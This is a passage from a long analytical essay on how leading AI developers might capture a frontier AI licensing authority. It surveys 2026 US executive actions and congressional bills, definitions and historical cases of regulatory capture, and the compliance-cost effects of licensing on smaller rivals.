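# Capture of a Frontier AI Licensing Authority by Leading Developers

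## What it would mean to license frontier AI

A company would need approval from a frontier AI licensing authority before it could train or release one of the most capable AI models. Governments already require similar approval for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Those regimes are all vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry over time turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. In AI the regulated industry would be very small, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its engineers would know far more about the products than most officials. Whether these companies could capture a licensing authority depends on what the authority decides, at what stage it decides, and whose evidence it relies on.

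A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Which models qualify therefore changes with each new release, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes. A legal definition has to be more stable, and drafters have tried several. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defined frontier models by potential harm, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, instead covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The two definitions can cover different models, because a very large model may be harmless, while a smaller one built by better methods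 may be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

Under a licence, a developer cannot release a model until it has shown that the model meets the standard and the authority has approved it. Weaker instruments do not make release depend on anyone's consent. Registration gives a government a record that a developer or model exists. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish something, such as a safety plan or test results, and in an audit an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. A company can satisfy all of these requirements and still release a dangerous model.

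A compulsory test is not a licence if the tester cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a government centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. If the centre is understaffed, models could be released before it has finished evaluating them. A licensing authority with the power to refuse would have a similar problem if its statute treated a missed deadline as approval.

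### One application, step by step

No US statute sets out a procedure for licensing a model, but current proposals contain enough elements to construct one. Suppose a developer is training a new model and wants to sell access to it.

The licensing authority must first determine whether a model needs a licence. A threshold based on the number of training operations requires little judgement, although officials still have to set the number and decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the criteria for modifications and could raise the threshold by rule. A threshold based on capability requires much more judgement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models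 have enough hacking ability to count as "covered". The director uses classified benchmarks, so the public cannot check these decisions.

The developer then submits a description of the model's safeguards and the results of its own tests, and provides access to the model. The company's staff exercise most of the judgement at this stage, because they choose which version of the model to provide, which internal results to include and what to withhold as a trade secret. An official judges only whether the submission is complete, and may have no way of knowing what is missing.

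Civil servants or a private organisation authorised by the government then test the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that they examine four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Their findings depend partly on choices such as which tasks to set, which tools to give the model and how long to keep trying after it fails. If they stop too early, they can miss an ability that an attacker who kept trying would find.

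Someone must still compare the risk measured in a test report with a standard, and the available standards are loose. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest people could read the same report and disagree, because they would need a forecast of the benefits, which the developer is best placed to supply, and a probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

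Approval can also come with conditions. The authority might allow release only to vetted customers, or require filters, monitoring and prompt accident reports. Officials would then have to decide who counts as vetted, and when the safeguards have worked well enough to lift the limits.

Finally, the authority may revoke the licence. A serious incident or a newly discovered way around the safeguards could lead it to suspend a model already in use. Officials must weigh incomplete evidence of danger against the certain disruption to customers who rely on the model, and the company will be able to describe that disruption in detail.

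Counting operations is almost the only step in this sequence that requires no expertise. At every other step, a company that knows more than the authority can influence the outcome without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a rule.

### The 2023 origins and the three designs of 2026

In the United States, the AI industry itself brought the idea to prominence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also records that OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year. Two months after the hearing, Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* gave a fuller argument: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities tend to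 spread. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcing compliance, with licences among the options.

Official interest then cooled as Washington grew more worried about overregulation. It returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking hacking ability. Within about five weeks that summer, the heads of all three leading developers published plans for outside scrutiny. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared the plans, each of which borrowed from an existing regulator.

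Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. Axios summarised this as a federal agency with blocking power from the first day, but Amodei leaves open whether the testing would be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

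In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the securities industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The AI body would have technical experts on its staff and a mostly independent board. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had been shown to work, all models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them to be sold in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it operating before the end of 2026.

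Altman's plan has the widest international scope. In the *Financial Times*, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example and called for a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

All three plans would have someone outside the company test a frontier model before its public release. They differ on who has the final say, and therefore on whom a company would have to influence. Under Amodei's plan it would be a government office, and under Hassabis's it would at first be an industry-funded body. Altman's forum would add foreign governments to the negotiation. Only Amodei's plan would let the state refuse a release from the start, so it is the closest of the three to a licence as usually understood.

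### What the US government does now

Congress has created no licensing authority, and the Trump administration has formally disclaimed one. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating company can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds, and that the review could miss risks if a major developer stayed out or the time allowed proved too short.

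The government's specialist testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it tested models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The center evaluates models but lacks a licensing authority's power to refuse them. It is also a weak institution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its officials now report informally to the White House.

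Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The measure ended public access altogether, although the Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. Axios reported that Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating the models' return with no established procedure to follow.

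On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch and changed course at the government's request. General release followed in July, after testing with the Commerce Department and, according to the Center for American Progress, citing Axios, a green light from the administration. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the lists of partners who receive the two companies' restricted models.

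The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

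Critics on both left and right call the result de facto licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government now determines the standards, the early recipients and the release date, and that its treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that a supposedly voluntary programme has become involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

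The White House answers that participation is voluntary. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House also presents its policy as a partnership with American industry and contrasts this with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach.

The White House has a point on the law, since no statute requires a developer to obtain approval. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress. Even the export controls have an uncertain legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found them a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list. But "licensing" is hard to dispute as a description of June and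 July, when two of the three leading developers could not offer a new model widely until officials agreed. The arrangement lacks the parts of a licensing regime that restrain the regulator: published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a route of appeal. Without these, an outsider who sees a model approved or held back cannot tell whether officials applied a technical standard, did the company a favour or punished it.

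### The bills before Congress

Several proposals, all still pending, would replace this improvisation with a statute. They differ most in what happens if the government does not act.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September comes closest to a full licence. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and model reviews in place, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, so a model would stay off the market if regulators did not act. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled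 Congress.

The FRONTIER Act reverses that default. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its referral that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The sponsors revised it in November. In the July version a developer needs no one's permission to release a model, and its duties grow with its size:

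- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years also registers, publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must retain an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment.

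The bill licenses verifiers rather than models. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a fresh finding for renewal. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order, whereas in a licensing system the company would have to justify its product. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, which would rule out a repeat of the June action on those grounds. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to maintain a way to shut a model down and would fine those that defied an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day, according to the office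 of Rep. Ted Lieu.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and were inviting comment on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and give the government emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules under it, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

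Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms from a Reuters report in mid-September, when no text was public and the extent of the blocking power was still under discussion. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

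## What counts as capture and what does not

People debating these proposals use "regulatory capture" for opposite complaints. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks applies the term to Amodei's strategy, which he thinks would produce strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with policy experts, who mostly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. A licensing authority could fail in either way. It could also make many correct decisions that please a leading developer, and a useful definition of capture has to exclude these.

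### Three definitions and a test

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) still treats this line as the seminal statement. Stigler later advised researchers to infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Under Stigler's method, a licensing authority that approved a safe model would look captured, because the developer would profit.

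Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture broadly as special interests affecting state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Neither definition fits frontier AI well, because the broad one would include a company that persuaded officials to adopt a good rule, and the narrow one would leave out an industry with several competing leaders.

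Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a definition between the two. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen in the law itself or in how officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

1. **A defensible account of the public interest.** It must be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. "Safe and beneficial AI" is too vague. "No release of a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" would do.
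2. **A shift away from that interest and toward the industry's.** This needs a baseline, such as the statute, the authority's earlier decisions or the written advice of its own testers.
3. **Industry action that caused the shift.** The company must have sought the change, and its efforts must plausibly account for an appreciable part of it. A motive is not enough.

Few historical cases meet this standard in full. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission could be made useful to the railroads because it satisfied the public demand for supervision, yet its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested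 observer predicted capture. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until Congress abolished it, the closest to a complete case. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies, including the board, had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in this case, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the board's shift in their favour is still lacking.

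Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. It could miss many cases at an AI licensing authority, since evidence of intent would be in company messages and records of private meetings that might surface years later, if at all. Wei and colleagues count an outcome against the public interest as capture if it results from industry influence, without requiring separate proof of intent. This looser standard seems adequate for opening an investigation, but closing an agency or declaring its past approvals worthless should require the stricter one.

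The choice of definition also affects how much capture a researcher finds. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 matching cases in 100 articles. The articles dated from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This is good evidence that companies tried many ways of influencing policy. But a case can fit a pattern even if policy did not shift in a harmful way, or if there is no proof that a company caused the shift.

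### Degrees and directions

Capture also varies in how much harm it does. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put the distinction into a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is weak as long as

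B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the left side falls below η. Suppose a licensing system brings benefits worth 100, costs 60, and needs only to break even, so that η is zero. Capture that destroys 30 leaves a net benefit of 10, and the system is still worth keeping. If capture destroys 50, the system does net harm.

The same amount of interference could therefore be tolerable in a very valuable regime but enough to justify abolishing a marginal one. For frontier AI, the largest term in B is the value of preventing disasters through licensing, which nobody can measure. Two people who agreed on how much the companies had interfered with the authority might still disagree on whether to abolish it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare in the United States, because they found little credible evidence of it.

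Capture can weaken rules or their enforcement, or it can use rules to keep competitors out. The first kind, corrosive capture, might appear in a licensing authority as a testing period that shrinks with every application, or as release conditions that officials lift before anyone has shown that the safeguards work. The second kind, entry-barrier capture, might appear as a testing requirement that costs far more than the risk justifies and that only the largest companies can afford.

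A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation. Those companies then avoid new compliance spending, while their competitors have to raise their own practices to match. If the practices are too lax to prevent serious harm, the same rule gives the public both a weak standard and less competition.

Stigler and his contemporaries worried mainly about entry barriers. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture has since become more common, as regulation of health, safety and the environment has grown. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts this history but concludes that "capture" has lost its meaning, because companies that want weaker rules don't want to take over the regulator and use it as a weapon. The wider usage is more practical for a licensing authority, because a developer might want approval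 to be easy for itself and hard for a newcomer, and could pursue both through the same officials.

### If the industry designed the agency

Some critics think the word "capture" misleads for a different reason. Timothy Carney, a columnist at the *Washington Examiner*, had already argued in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026) that big companies often seek regulation. A week later, on 21 September, he objected in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that no capture is necessary when big business is "the father of the regulations" and already controls them. The objection has some force, since the leading developers have proposed designs for their own oversight.

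Carney has found a real weakness in the usual picture, in which an agency starts out honest and is captured over time. An investigator who looked only for changes in behaviour would clear an authority that had favoured the leading developers from its first day. But Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the writing of laws as well as their application, so an industry can capture a regulation before any agency exists to enforce it. The investigator then has to use an alternative design as the baseline, such as an earlier draft of the bill or a rival proposal, instead of the agency's past conduct.

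The fact that a developer proposed a law would prove little about capture by itself. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing, showing capture would require evidence that some feature of the law served Anthropic at the public's expense, and that Anthropic's efforts had put or kept it there. The remedy also depends on whether the problem began in the agency or in the statute. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules might fix an agency that had drifted toward the industry's interests, but they could not fix a statute that gave the industry what it wanted from the start.

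### Failures that resemble capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and it may fail or may improve the decision. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Those figures measure lobbying effort, but not which policies changed or whether the changes were bad.

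Rent-seeking is the pursuit of income through government favour instead of through better or cheaper products. It overlaps with capture, but a company can seek a subsidy or tariff without influencing any regulator. The economist Mark Calabria classes much occupational licensing as rent-seeking, including entry restrictions on hairdressers and florists. In AI, motives are harder to determine. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that industry could steer safety regulation to its advantage, although many people with no commercial interest want such regulation because they fear serious harm. When a company seeking an advantage and a campaigner seeking safety support the same rule, the rule has to be judged on its effects.

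Honest deference to experts is hard to tell apart from capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, showed that regulators of complex industries may have to rely on companies for specialised information even when they are pursuing the public interest. The results will tend to favour the industry, but they may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. The deference looks more like capture if the companies created the dependence, for instance by withholding information that would have let officials reach their own judgement.

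Regulators also fail without industry influence. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* describes agencies committed to the public interest that take four to eight years or longer to issue a significant rule, because Congress, presidents and courts have added procedures while resources have shrunk. An AI authority with too few testers could similarly miss a dangerous ability without being captured. But the same failure could count as capture if developers had lobbied to keep the authority's budget small.

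An overly cautious authority may refuse sound models because its officials expect more blame for one disaster than for many useful products that never appear. Such refusals go against the public interest and may protect companies whose models are already on sale, but they are entry-barrier capture only if those companies worked to bring them about. Pressure from a president or Congress can also distort decisions, whether or not an industry is behind it. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, became a standard example of a captured agency, but the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it toward what the industry wanted.

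Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's outlook without any bargain. They count it as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated that outlook for private gain.

### Four decisions, examined

The definition is easiest to test on decisions an AI licensing authority might make. Each decision below would benefit a leading developer.

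**A developer supports a rule that the public also wants.** Suppose OpenAI lobbies for compulsory reporting of serious accidents, most voters agree, and the authority adopts it. OpenAI has got its way, but policy has not moved away from the public interest. A close parallel is the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of broadcast frequencies. Later writers attributed the refusal to established stations that wanted to limit competition, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, had supported the decision. In the AI case, an investigator would do better to examine the details of the rule, such as a definition of "serious" that excluded OpenAI's most common accidents.

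**The authority approves every application because every model is sound.** Developers who know the standard may hold back models that would fail it, so a 100% approval rate alone does not show whether the authority reviews applications properly or approves them automatically. Better evidence would come from having separate testers re-examine a sample of approved models without knowing the original result, or from comparing the approvals with later accidents. If the testers found dangerous abilities that the authority had overlooked, that would establish a departure from the public interest, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the companies had caused it.

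**The authority blocks a small rival's model because it is hazardous.** The leading developers may gain customers the rival would have won, and may even have reported the hazard, but neither fact makes the refusal wrong. Regulation can favor large companies without being captured. The test is whether the authority would also refuse a leading developer's model with the same hazard. If it had approved such a model a month earlier, the refusal would look like selective enforcement. But the authority might have learned something in the meantime, so showing capture would require evidence that the larger companies had secured the different treatment.

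**The authority adopts a developer's test because no other exists.** This is the hardest of the four cases to classify. At the time of adoption it is honest deference, and refusing the test might leave the authority with no way to measure the risk. But it could become capture later. Suppose a university publishes a better test two years later, the developer's models do worse on it, and the developer persuades officials to keep the old one. All the elements of capture would then be present, even though the authority would only be continuing a practice that had once been reasonable.

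### What experts feared in 2024

The most detailed evidence on what capture might look like in AI comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024. Interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

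Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured US policy. The majority worried that it would secure weak regulation or none, and some feared rules that overemphasized one goal at the expense of others. Interviewees only partly agreed on what the public interest was. In 15 interviews, experts said that regulation should prevent harm, but interviewees named 14 goals in all, including innovation, privacy and fairness. Some accusations of capture may therefore be disagreements about what regulation is for.

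Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation to affect competition, the complaint that dominates public argument. One expert thought companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not succeeded in selling their products. That reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. Another expert thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. That is still a good reason to doubt that licensing fees would be the main obstacle for a newcomer at the frontier, but it hardly applies to smaller companies that adapt existing models.

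The researchers also asked how companies exert influence. These were the channels that interviewees named most often:

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials toward certain risks, measurements and remedies, and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby, hold private meetings and host events |
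| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research, supply computing power and promote scholars who share their views |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only favourable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people with technical skill or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and what they publish |

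Other channels seemed minor at the time. Four experts considered donations and gifts important, and only one described deliberate obstruction of procedures. These counts are a poor guide to which channel works best, because they reflect how many experts had a channel in mind after the interviewers had shown them a list of possible channels.

The interviews also predate the proposals of 2026. None of the experts interviewed suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the institutions that would regulate them, but by the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading developers were doing so in public.

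These experts' main fear calls for a different response from the fear of excessive regulation. Dickinson argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, provoke wonder, then alarm, then hasty laws that entrench established companies. He would rely mostly on courts applying general law, such as liability for harm and the rules against fraud, to new cases. Calabria likewise holds that the best way to prevent capture is often not to regulate. This approach makes sense if companies want regulation to exclude rivals, but if they want to escape regulation, it gives them what they want without their having to capture a regulator.

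Both camps can agree on why AI might be especially prone to capture. As Dickinson explains, the gains from a favourable rule go to a few companies that have good reason to fight for it, while the costs are spread across a public in which no one loses enough to organise. Legislators and agencies also lack the detailed knowledge needed to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. Both features are unusually strong in frontier AI, because there are three leading developers and much of the relevant evidence is inside their systems.

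The same companies are also rivals, which limits what they can pursue together. Carpenter and Moss expect firms to unite more easily behind lower costs, which help them all, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could probably agree on a shorter review for every model, but they would find it harder to agree on a standard that only one of them already met.

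## Why licensing could favour the largest companies

Critics of licensing mostly fear entry-barrier capture. They expect rules that the leading developers can meet and newcomers cannot. Their argument has four steps:

1. A favourable rule is worth a lot to a few companies and costs everyone else a little, so the companies fight harder for it.
2. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, which makes it a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.
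3. The leading developers can influence both the rules and the officials who apply them.
4. Licensing therefore shields the leading developers from competition.

The argument fails if any step does, and all four are open to challenge.

### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a small group each have more at stake than members of a large one, and so have more reason to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing rule keeps rivals out of the market, so 100 million customers each pay $5 a year more for AI and three developers share the extra $500 million. No customer will campaign to save $5. Each developer gains about $167 million a year, and could spend $50 million of it defending the rule and still keep about $117 million.

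Stigler used Olson's reasoning to explain why regulation tends to serve producers. He described a market for regulation, in which the outcome depends on supply and demand. Laffont and Tirole (1988) recount in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that economists broadened this theory after powerful consumer groups emerged in the 1970s. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, officials arbitrate between competing interests and do not always side with business.

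The history of American airlines includes one example that supports Stigler and another that supports Peltzman. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It let the sixteen established airlines keep their routes, and over nearly four decades it refused almost a hundred petitions for new service. By 1978, according to FindLaw, six of the sixteen had disappeared and no new major airline had entered the market. The remaining ten held 90% of the market.

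In 1975 the board's new chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment that would let new and existing airlines start or end services. Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, with United the main exception, but Congress removed their protection by passing the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984, according to the Library of Congress (2022). The airlines that opposed deregulation were few and had far more at stake than any of the millions of passengers, but they lost once people in government took up the passengers' case.

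Unusually, though, the reformers could easily show what regulation cost, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's authority and charged much less. If an AI licensing authority kept a start-up's model off the market, nobody would know how good or cheap it would have been. Foreign models might provide a comparison, but only while Americans could still use them.

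The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent for what is happening in AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the board could turn an airline away if existing carriers already served a route well enough, and an authority that judged only safety could not refuse a developer on similar grounds. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 made the same distinction by ending control of fares and routes while leaving safety regulation with the FAA. A safety regulator can still exclude newcomers, but mainly through the cost and delay of meeting its rules.

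### One compliance bill, three companies

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, outside auditors, security and legal work, whatever the size of the company. The table compares a start-up, a growing rival and a large lab, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million. All the numbers are invented.

| | Start-up | Growing rival | Large lab |
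|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $600 million | $20 billion |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | 50% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue, with exemption | 0% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The start-up would probably close or never open without the exemption. The exemption reduces its bill to zero but creates a problem for companies near the revenue threshold. A business that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue goes from owing nothing to owing $20 million, or about 40% of its profit if its profit margin is 10%. Its owners might slow its growth or sell it to a large lab, which already pays for a compliance department.

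Waiting for a licence can hurt a small company more than paying for it. A large lab can keep selling its existing models while it waits three months for a licence. A start-up with one product and a payroll of $5 million a month would spend $15 million on payroll during the same wait, before it could sell anything.

Size exemptions also create a safety risk, because a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model. Legislators who raise the threshold to protect competition leave more models untested.

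Anthropic's legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would regulate a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act has a higher computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but every developer above it has some duties, however little it earns. A start-up with a very large model and a modest budget could therefore have duties under the FRONTIER Act and none under Anthropic's plan.

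Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. The exemption would not cover these well-funded companies, which matter most for competition at the frontier, but they are also the newcomers best able to pay. The $20 million bill in the example would be only 2% of a $1 billion annual research budget. A slow review or an official's discretion would be more likely to hold them back than the bill.

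Nobody has measured what a frontier licence would do to competition. The nearest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found a larger effect in Google's app store, where about a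 third of apps left and half as many new ones entered.

These studies support the claim that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. They are weaker evidence about licensing with a size exemption, because a law covering millions of small businesses differs greatly from one covering perhaps ten large ones. The temporary rise in vendor concentration also shows that early measurements can exaggerate a rule's lasting effect.

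Heavy regulation can also coexist with plenty of competition. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although each must follow food safety and labour rules. He accepted that large chains probably comply more easily. But restaurants are cheap to open, so the example is weak evidence about an industry with three leading companies. Kahn's other example, carmaking, is a closer comparison because that industry is concentrated, though he does not think regulation is the main reason.

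### What it takes to keep an agency quiet

A developer that fails to get the rule it wants can still try to influence the officials who apply the rules. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published the standard economic model of this influence in 1991. In the model, an agency investigates a firm, and a legislature relies on the agency's reports.

In the original model, the firm knows whether its technology makes its costs low or high, but the legislature does not. The legislature reimburses those costs, so a low-cost firm profits if the legislature believes its costs are high. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's actual costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and report that it found nothing. Because the legislature cannot tell when the agency is hiding proof, a low-cost firm is willing to pay the agency to do so.

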